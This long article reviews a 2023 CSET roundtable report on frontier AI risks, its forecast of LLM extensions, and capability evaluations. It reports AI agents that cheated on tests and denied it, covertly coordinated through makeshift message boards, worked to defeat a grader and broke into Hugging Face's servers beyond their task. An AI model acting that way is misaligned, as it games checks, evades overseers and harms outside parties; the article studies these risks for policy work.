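# "Skating to Where the Puck Is Going": the 2023 CSET report on anticipating risks from frontier AI

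## How the report was made and what kind of evidence it offers

*Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, by Toner, Ji and colleagues, is a 23-page policy report on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, published it in October 2023. The report summarises a virtual roundtable that CSET hosted that July with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The participants broadly agreed that more capable systems were likely within a few years. AI companies had begun to test for dangerous abilities, which the participants considered a useful first step but not a complete safeguard. The report's main advice to governments was to build enough expertise of their own to check the companies' work.

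The title comes from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who spoke of skating to where the puck is going to be. In 2023 most people, including lawmakers, knew advanced AI through chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Participants at the roundtable thought that "most debates about the future of AI are anchored in current technologies". Google DeepMind later quoted this line in *Pathways & Ideas*, a chapter of its summary of the year's events. The worry was that laws take years to write, and one designed around a chatbot that answers questions may fit badly once the same kind of model can act on the internet.

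CSET opened in 2019 and had more than 60 full-time staff by 2023. It writes for officials and legislators. According to its annual report for 2023, it had more than 600 engagements with decision-makers that year, and the roundtable took place on 12 July.

*Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), an article from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, names all ten participants. Helen Toner, Jessica Ji and John Bansemer worked at CSET, and Lucy Lim, Matt Botvinick and Mikel Rodriguez at Google DeepMind. Chris Painter came from ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. Jess Whittlestone came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Court Corley was the Pacific Northwest laboratory's chief scientist for AI. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar did security research at Microsoft and had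 two affiliations at the University of California, Berkeley. CSET's catalogue lists only Toner, Ji, Bansemer and Lim as authors, presumably because they wrote the report. If so, Lim, whose employer co-hosted the discussion, helped decide which parts of it went into the report.

The event was part of a series of nine roundtables that Google DeepMind arranged with outside organisations during 2023, according to the company's *The Changing Landscape of AI*, an undated synthesis that reads in places like a draft. Each led to a written report. The Royal Society of Arts took on education, and the British Science Association took on scientific research. The count of nine is slightly generous, since it includes a student exhibition and a workshop with the Brookings Institution. Google DeepMind's *Genesis of the Project* explains that policymakers often ask the company for recommendations, sometimes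 on matters it knows less well, such as jobs. This motive fits a roundtable on food security better than one on the future of advanced AI models, which Google DeepMind knew more about than most of the people it could have invited.

### The summer of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. CSET staff spent the first months of 2023 briefing congressional and executive branch officials who suddenly wanted to understand the technology.

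Six days before the roundtable, 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper that shaped much of the debate. They argued that the most advanced models pose three problems for regulators: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. They thought industry self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. Nine days after the roundtable, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

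The white paper and the CSET report agree on a good deal, but they come from the same circle of people, so a concern that appears in both was not raised independently. Whittlestone was one of the white paper's six lead authors, and Lim and Toner both gave feedback on it, according to its acknowledgements.

CSET's newsletter of 26 October 2023 lists the report among that month's publications. The same issue reports that the Senate was holding a series of forums on AI, that senators were working on rival bills, and that the White House was expected to issue an executive order within days. It also reports that paying users of ChatGPT could now talk to it and show it pictures, and that Google had connected its chatbot Bard to Gmail and Google Drive. The July roundtable had discussed five extensions of LLMs, including handling several kinds of input and using outside tools, so part of the forecast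 was reaching customers while the report was still being prepared.

### What counts as "frontier AI"

Toner and colleagues used "frontier" for models "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting edge" and gave no threshold of size, cost or performance. Google DeepMind acknowledged in *Opportunities & Risks*, another chapter of its synthesis, that there was not yet an agreed definition.

CSET was working on a stricter definition of frontier AI at the same time. Over the summer it ran a series of workshops with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on how a regulator might define frontier AI and what it might require of developers. Toner and Fist (2023) described the lessons in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a post published the same month as the roundtable report. They found that some people used "frontier" for models at or beyond the cutting edge,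 which change as the field advances, while others used it for any model above a certain level of risk, however old. The white paper used the risk-based meaning, defining frontier models as highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety.

GPT-4 shows how much the two definitions differ. In July 2023 it was plainly a frontier model in the cutting-edge sense, but Anderljung and colleagues thought that no model then in use appeared to have abilities as dangerous as those they had in mind. That puts GPT-4 outside their definition or at most on its border. A model can also meet their definition without being cutting-edge, because a model that is dangerous enough stays a frontier model permanently, even after many better ones are released. GPT-4 had long since dropped out of the cutting-edge group by 2026.

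Neither version was ready for use in law. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues admitted that theirs was not precise enough for regulation, and noted that some of them would have preferred to define the frontier by the push for new and broad capabilities. Toner and Fist also favored focusing on the cutting edge. They argued that governments know least about the newest general-purpose models, so the rules should begin by making those models visible to governments.

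Companies still need to know whether a rule covers them, and "cutting edge" is too vague a term for that. Training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model, was the obvious candidate for a measurable threshold. It tracks capability fairly well, regulators can measure it, and a threshold based on it would spare small firms, because the largest training runs of 2023 cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The white paper suggested 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a possible starting point, perhaps more than any model had used by then. Toner and Fist doubted that such a threshold would work for long, because new methods might reach the same abilities with less compute and developers would have a reason to account for their compute creatively. They compared the threshold to the US rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people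 to split large payments into smaller ones.

Workshop participants therefore considered combining compute with other criteria, such as scores on benchmark tests, the money or energy spent on a model, and how deeply it had become part of society. They left open what to do about narrow systems that might still be dangerous, such as an advanced successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

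This problem has persisted since the report. *Frontier AI: Capabilities and Risks*, a UK government discussion paper from October 2023, used a moving standard much like CSET's, covering general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) described the scope of frontier regulation as particularly hard to define because a rule can easily miss risky systems or cover harmless ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold, and now includes agents and robots built on the models.

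The loose phrase "slightly beyond" suited a conversation about the near future, since it let the participants discuss systems that did not exist yet. It is less suited to the policy proposals, because a duty to report dangerous capabilities requires a list of who must report.

### What a roundtable can establish

The report offers the informed judgement of roundtable participants. The roundtable ran no experiment and the report gave no probabilities, so the main clue to how firmly the participants held a view is the wording. CSET's executive summary describes "broad consensus" that more capable systems were coming, but only "several participants" thought the existing arrangement might leave too much of the responsibility for managing risk with industry. In a group of ten, "several" might mean three people or seven. The timing is also vague, because "within the next few years" sets no date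 by which the expectations can be checked.

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a different format, a two-day event that brought together subject experts and professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus. Participants worked through scenarios and estimated how likely particular developments were, including meaningful US policy action on AI, which they rated unlikely. The CSET report's expectations are harder to prove wrong than estimates like these, which also makes it harder to give the report full credit when its expectations come true.

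Toner and colleagues openly called the concerns "speculative" because the abilities in question had appeared only in "primitive forms", but argued that it would be irresponsible to wait for proof when the harm might be so severe. The argument holds if the probability of disaster is more than negligible, but the exact probability matters a great deal once the measures become expensive. A vague sense that something might go wrong is enough reason to ask companies for their test results, but a much weaker reason to require a licence to train a model, for example. A discussion without probabilities gives legislators little help in deciding how far to go between the two.

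*What We Learned*, Google DeepMind's own review of the series, acknowledges several limits of the format. The reading material that participants received beforehand influenced how they framed the discussion. They sometimes found it easier to agree about existing problems than about future ones. Generative AI dominated many of the conversations because everyone was already thinking about it. The review covers all the events together, but this last point fits the roundtable rather well. The roundtable set out to look past the chatbots of 2023, yet all five developments it expected were additions to the language models behind those chatbots. That was not necessarily a mistake if the field was heading toward language models, but the group had little to offer on what might replace them.

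The roundtable's "broad consensus" may also partly reflect who was invited. Toner and Fist wrote that the CNAS workshops included both sceptics and supporters of frontier regulation, but CSET's summary doesn't say the same of the roundtable.

### The companies at the table

The best reason to invite developers is that they know what they are building. In July 2023, outsiders had to guess at the next generation of models from published papers and finished products, while people inside Google DeepMind could see unreleased work. The central forecast came from Google DeepMind. According to a note in *Opportunities & Risks*, its five extensions are drawn from material that Botvinick presented at the roundtable. This makes the forecast better informed than most, but it is not an outside prediction, because a laboratory that describes where AI is going is partly describing its own plans.

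The same people deserve less deference on policy questions. A large developer has an interest in which risks receive attention and who pays to deal with them. Toner and Fist themselves warned of regulatory capture, where powerful incumbents bend the rules to their own advantage. The roundtable report contains ideas a company might dislike, such as mandatory reporting, and others it would welcome, such as reduced liability for firms that disclose problems responsibly. The remark about industry bearing too much responsibility could be a call for closer supervision or a request for relief. Nothing here shows that Google DeepMind steered the conclusions, but an outsider cannot check because the summary does not attribute its policy ideas to particular speakers.

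The executive summary includes a disclaimer that the themes do not necessarily reflect the organisational views of the hosts, CSET and Google DeepMind. CSET's two-page handout, *Summary of "Skating to Where the Puck is Going"*, extends the disclaimer to the recommendations. This is normal for a roundtable and probably helped people to speak freely, but it also means that neither organisation committed itself to the themes or recommendations.

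No AI developer appears on CSET's 2023 donor list. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, had given CSET more than $100 million. The Musk Foundation had given between $1 million and $6 million, and Elon Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in the month of the roundtable.

The closest tie to a developer on CSET's side was Toner's seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment in September 2021, and Hetzner (2024), writing in *Fortune*, confirms that she stayed until late 2023. The report's lead author therefore helped govern a leading AI company both when the roundtable met and when CSET published the report. The author note on her post with Fist discloses the position and says it was unpaid. Neither the executive summary nor the two-page handout mentions it, but this proves little, since short summaries rarely carry author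 notes and the seat was public knowledge. Four of the ten participants worked for Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so with Toner, half of them had a formal role at a company whose products were under discussion.

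## The forecast: five ways AI systems would grow more capable

The roundtable's forecast, drawn from Matthew Botvinick's presentation, listed five extensions of LLMs: multimodality, tool use, deeper reasoning and planning, larger and more capable memory, and more interaction between AI systems. CSET's two-page handout calls them "foreseeable extensions". Developers were already working on all five in July 2023, so the prediction was that the extensions would soon work well enough to make the systems much riskier.

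A hard test of the forecast came in July 2026, almost exactly three years later. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, the successor to the group that Chris Painter represented at the roundtable, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

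### The five extensions

A multimodal system can take in or produce several kinds of material, such as text, images, audio and video. It converts them all into the same sort of numerical representation, so one model can answer a written question about a photograph. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) warned that multimodal and web-connected systems might spread misinformation and be easier to attack. An attacker can, for example, hide instructions in a picture where a person would not notice them. In July 2026, Toner (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that agents operate a computer much as a person does. Agents that use ordinary windows and buttons usually have to read the screen as an image.

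Tool use lets a model act on things outside itself. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a few lines of code, in an agreed format. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Toner and colleagues expected in 2023 that frontier systems would soon work with the open internet and with users' own data and applications. According to *Opportunities & Risks*, some participants found tool use the most concerning near-term capability, partly because of "the wide array of potential actions it enables" and partly because the stakes could be high and the outcomes hard to predict. A model with tools can act on a bad idea itself, without a person having to follow its advice. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests could install software and run commands, and Wijk and colleagues report that this was enough for them to find a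 way onto the open internet.

A model with deeper reasoning and planning works through intermediate steps, detects mistakes and tries another approach. In 2023, AI companies were already testing for long-term planning and error correction as possible dangers in themselves. Error correction can make a long plan much more likely to succeed. If a plan has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 8% of the time. If the model also catches and repairs four out of five of its errors, the figure rises to about 60%. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents ran for several days. One probed its surroundings for at least seven hours before concluding that its assigned problem had no solution.

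By January 2026, the forecast about memory had come only partly true. A model's memory depends in part on its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Developers can enlarge the window or let the model keep notes outside it. Most of the agents that METR studied had very long records, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). But Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) wrote in the CSET report *When AI Builds AI* that AI systems still had no way to accumulate knowledge or skills over time as people do, and had only their training data and whatever someone supplied for the task.

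The documents describe the fifth extension differently. CSET's executive summary lists "increased interaction between AI systems", while *Opportunities & Risks* lists interaction between the systems and their users, which chatbots already had. CSET's version is the more interesting prediction because a group of agents can divide up work and share discoveries, so a safety test of one agent may reveal little about what the group can do. By August 2026, such teamwork was routine enough that METR's investigators used AI agents, which often directed trees of sub-agents, to read the transcripts of the break-in.

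### A phishing campaign and a chemical weapon

In 2023, Toner and colleagues used an example about fraud to illustrate how the extensions combine. The example is spear-phishing, which means sending people deceptive messages tailored to them individually. If a model has a short context window of 8,000 words, and the research and correspondence for each victim take 1,000, it can keep track of at most eight people, so a campaign against 10,000 seems out of reach.

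If the model can save files and run programs, it no longer needs to fit the whole campaign in its context window. It can work on one person at a time, record the result and go on to the next, while ordinary software does the repetitive parts. The context window is as short as before, but it no longer prevents the model from running the campaign. A tester who examined only the model, without these tools, would have concluded that it was safe.

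Google has since reported that government-backed attackers use language models to choose targets and write phishing messages quickly. People still direct these operations, so the cases fall short of the example, in which the model runs the campaign itself.

The report's other example shows how a capability can look more dangerous than it is. A model might produce instructions for making a chemical weapon, but the instructions could still be harmless if the authorities strictly control the necessary ingredients. The developer does not run those controls and may know little about them. If they fail in one country, the same model becomes more dangerous there.

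In both examples, the risk depends on the whole system and its surroundings. OpenAI's safety rules, updated in April 2025, also take tools into account. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the rules' threshold for critical cyber risk refers to what a "tool-augmented model" can do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of problems in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". From 7 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked in isolation. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off that model's filters against hacking for the test.

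An estimated 30 to 40% of the problems in ExploitGym were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these problems looked for other ways to get a passing score. All of them could install software from the same internal store, and on 8 July one agent discovered that it could leave messages there in folder names. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

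Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any problem. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag that did not come from the intended flaw. They spent most of the next few days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not installed.

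One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents pressed others, whose budgets were nearly used up, to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores. The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of similar tests, with clues about the grader. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon they could run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined in, although their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as outside their task. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

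Toner, writing a month before METR published its findings, said the models had set out to steal the answers. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, and that many were already confident their problems had no solution. This makes the incident a better test of the forecast, because researching a grader for days takes much more planning than copying an answer.

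Four of the five extensions clearly played a part. The software store was a simple tool that needed only minimal permissions, and the agents' use of it to exchange messages is a good example of the unpredictable outcomes that worried participants in 2023. The message board also served as memory. When a reset wiped an agent's recent history, its messages on the board survived, and the agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. Planning and interaction account for the scale of the operation. Multimodality had no evident role, because the traffic METR describes was text, code and data files.

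It is less clear how much the agents gained by working together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent would probably have missed. They also say some of the coordination may have been a distraction. During the period studied, the agents never found the general cheat they were looking for.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and agreed on seven questions with the company, six of which closely resembled ones METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the published text, though the researchers say that, beyond the cuts they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the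 two models involved in the attack. It made errors and often sided uncritically with the agent whose transcript it was reading. The message count comes from a copy of the board itself and is fairly reliable, but the stories about particular agents deserve more caution.

Surrounding conditions mattered here too, for both the attackers and the defenders. The agents needed credentials that someone had left in public and a shared store that did not separate its users. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the company turned to that model because safeguards on American ones, meant to stop attackers, hindered its defence.

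### How good was the forecast?

The forecast was right about the direction of progress. A CSET report on a 2024 workshop still called AI agents "somewhat rudimentary", though improving quickly, and two years later they could carry out an intrusion over several days. The success rate on the British government's self-replication tests also rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

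The forecast's timing can't be scored because the report gives no dates or probabilities, only the phrase "within the next few years". A testable prediction would be something like "a 60% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI system breaks into a company without human direction".

Others shared the participants' expectations. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) notes that security experts had warned for years of sophisticated, multistep attacks by AI. The list still deserves some credit for separating the capabilities, which let a reader in 2023 see why a chatbot with tools and notes differed from one without them.

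But the list covers only abilities, which do not explain why the agents attacked anyone when no criminal had given them the idea. Toner points to "reward hacking", the tendency of AI systems to reach the goals people give them by unintended means, including cheating. Better planning and tools make a system more useful to its owner if it stays within its task but more dangerous if it does not, and readers cannot tell from the five extensions which to expect.

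### From capability to harm

*Opportunities & Risks* distinguishes between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it causes significant harm, and argues that policy responses will depend more on the latter. People sometimes need time to build a capability into products or learn how to misuse it, which gives governments time to prepare. The chapter cites CSET's report for several related points but not for this one, so the distinction belongs to Google DeepMind's wider series and not specifically to the July 2023 roundtable.

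The AI Security Institute similarly observes that AI able to automate most office work might exist for a considerable time before businesses adopt it widely. Such a delay protects people only from harms that need many users, and the break-in needed just one company running a test. OpenAI says that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May 2026. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the internal software store, and on 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage there. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store with a fresh copy and restarted its experiments on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face was under way by 11 July, about two weeks after the agent gained administrator access, so a government that waited for evidence of harm would have had almost no time to act.

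This is the best argument for the 2023 participants' view that waiting for proof of dangerous capabilities would be irresponsible. If proof and harm can come within weeks of each other, work on rules that take years to write has to start while the danger is still speculative.

The objection is that attention and money spent on hypothetical dangers can't be spent on real ones. According to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*, Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal stressed the need to deal with current harms and not focus solely on future ones. His example was Signal's response to Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves images of a user's screen. A California State Assembly paper presented legislators with a similar dilemma, contrasting the concrete, common risks of automated decision systems with those of frontier models, which it called speculative and remote but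 possibly catastrophic.

The objection is strong against any programme expensive enough to crowd out work on privacy or discrimination. Its strength also depends on the danger in question. Autonomous hacking by AI was no longer speculative after the July 2026 break-in, but that incident is weak evidence about chemical weapons, where physical obstacles remain.

### When AI builds AI

CSET returned to forecasting in July 2025 with a closed workshop on using AI to speed up AI research. For a day and a half, it brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues published the results in January 2026. Companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them to the public. One employee described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than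 he could have made himself.

The participants broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion" was possible and warranted preparation, but they disagreed sharply about how likely it was. In such a scenario, AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do so faster, and people can no longer follow or control the process. Much of this could happen inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act outside it.

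Some expected AI to do a growing share of the research and to speed it up tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond. In a variant of this view, automation spreads but each advance becomes so much harder that progress levels off. Others appealed to Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about bottlenecks. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Automating 80% of research at a hundred times human speed therefore makes the whole process a little less than five times faster, because people still do the remaining fifth at their old pace. In another model, progress may be very rapid but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

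New evidence may not settle how fast AI will progress, because each side can explain away results that don't fit its view. The 2026 report gives the example of models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a deep limit, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software. By July 2026, Toner was describing agents that used computers much as people do. That supports those who expected fast progress on this point, but the other side can accept it and point to a different bottleneck.

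The experts also disagreed about what would follow if AI research were automated. Some found it obvious that a system able to do such research would be good at most other things. Others thought the system would still need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the physical world, and that this would give governments time to respond.

METR's investigation provides a little mixed evidence on research work. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done a comparable study in the time available without AI. But the AI analysts made mistakes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would mostly have avoided. The three investigators could check only part of the work, so human checking was the bottleneck, much as Amdahl's law would predict.

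Neither CSET's executive summary of the 2023 report nor its handout mentions AI that automates AI research. The idea was not new, since the computer scientist I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1964. The extensions include many of the abilities that would help AI do research, such as better planning, tool use and teamwork, but neither document mentions this connection. The closest item is autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Automated research differs because it could produce a better system rather than more copies of the same one.

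## Tests for dangerous capabilities and what they can show

In 2023, the dangerous-capability evaluations that AI companies ran on their most advanced models looked for six abilities, according to CSET:

- autonomous replication
- knowledge of how to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations, or hacking
- manipulation, persuasion and deception of the people who deal with the model
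- long-term planning and error correction
- situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own development, testing and deployment

Hacking skill and weapons knowledge matter mainly when someone with bad intentions uses the model, while a model that can replicate itself might escape control without anyone misusing it. Planning is harmless by itself but makes most of the other capabilities more dangerous. Situational awareness makes testing harder, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

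Companies' priorities have since moved away from this list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. These policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, the last of which is not on CSET's list. Only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker Nvidia list manipulation, and only Magic, a coding start-up, lists autonomous replication by name, though a few others use broader headings such as "loss of control".

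### How an evaluation works

The question "Can this model hack?" is too vague to test, so an evaluation starts with a specific route to harm. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the route starts with an attacker who already has access to a company's network and wants to take over the whole network.

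The testers then choose tasks that stand in for the real activity. For example, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

Next, testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. AISI explicitly told the model to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Testers often also switch off a model's safeguards, because they can learn little about its ability from a refusal.

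To interpret the result, evaluators need something to compare it with. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can also compare the result with a threshold it set in advance, then decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait. Developers publish these thresholds in frontier safety policies, along with what they will do when a model reaches one.

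ARC Evals, METR's predecessor, ran an early test of this kind on GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. The testers found the model ineffective at gathering resources, copying itself and avoiding being shut down. They had not trained it specially for these tasks, and it might have done better if they had. According to *SOCK* (2025), a paper that introduces a later replication test, agents in other 2023 tests could complete simple but risky operations and outline plausible plans for harder ones, but struggled to carry out long tasks.

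Tests of biological capabilities need a different design, since nobody can ethically test a model by having people make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes two substitutes. If experts think a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back, testers can check whether a model helps novices follow laboratory procedures. They can also have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

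### Is there such a thing as dangerous knowledge?

Comparing people with and without a model matters because of an objection to the report's whole list. Alec Muffett, a British security engineer, quoted part of the list on his blog and thanked the AI community for drawing so many "professional fearmongers" away from his own field. He read the report as assuming that some knowledge is too dangerous to be on the internet, that people are not already at risk of deceit, and that attack tools are the problem in cybersecurity. In his view, the real problem is the flaws those tools exploit. He expected to hear that AI changes the scale of these problems, and answered that his field had made the same argument about spam and lost.

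His point about knowledge is sound but limited. A model that recites a fact changes very little if people can already find that fact with a web search.

The reply is that tests should measure how much a model adds to the sources a person already has, which testers call uplift, rather than the facts themselves. Companies concede a good part of Muffett's case in their policies. According to METR, Microsoft puts a model in its lowest risk category for these weapons if it only repeats public information. OpenAI's "High" threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, every release might add only a little and none would ever cross the threshold.

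Whether models provide this much help is an empirical question, and the published judgements come largely from developers. OpenAI found that its research agent, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats before the company added safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company is treating all three models in that family as High for biological and chemical risk, but a company may apply such a label out of caution without having measured the uplift. A trial that compares novices with and without the model would be much better evidence. Anthropic has used such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress as head of the Frontier Model Forum, called for uplift studies of hacking too. So Muffett's objection doesn't invalidate the category, but he could still be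 right about any particular model.

His argument is weaker for hacking. Fixing flaws is still the best defence, and AISI recommended prompt security updates after its Mythos test, but defenders can only fix flaws they know about. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A tool that can do this also increases the number of flaws available to attackers.

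### What recent tests found

The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

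Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50. It also lists the caveats: AISI had turned the cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. These make it hard to say what would happen at a real company, but they matter less for the comparison between models, at least if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and still made no progress.

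A separate test found a smaller jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured how often each model could attack real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human ideas of difficulty are at best a rough guide to how well models will do. On its own, the perfect score on Zero Energy could give too favorable an impression of their abilities, because the bottom row contains zeros.

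Autonomy is harder to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a human would need for the task. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counts cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, if it excludes those attempts.

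METR trusts none of these numbers, so its own test did not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. METR still concluded that it could not, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The problem extends beyond GPT-5.6 Sol. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI examined cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

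A model that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so, and AISI's rising success rates on self-replication measure only the ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test of whether agents copy themselves without being asked. The agent runs an online service on a cluster of computers and has to cope with heavy demand or a shortage of resources, and its instructions don't mention replication.

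METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers both what AI agents can do and what they tend to do. METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months.

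### How much warning a test gives

According to the 2023 report, evaluations could "at best" provide an early indication of some potential risks. Later evidence mostly supports this modest claim.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. Completing an attack shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may still be capable, because the testers may have been unlucky or may not have got the best out of it. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed.

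AISI ran into this problem within weeks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on technology that controls industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also succeeded 6 times on The Last Ones, up from 3.

The same study limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in a set of shorter tests. AISI acknowledges that this understates their ability, but without the limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. At that rate, a reassuring result goes out of date quickly. GPT-5.6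 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy, with no sign that its successor would solve it every time.

*Opportunities & Risks* also records a warning from the 2023 roundtables that evaluations usually investigate one particular risk and may overlook worrying abilities outside it. A test of hacking skill can itself cause harm, as happened at Hugging Face. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes another incident, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation, although this was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls.

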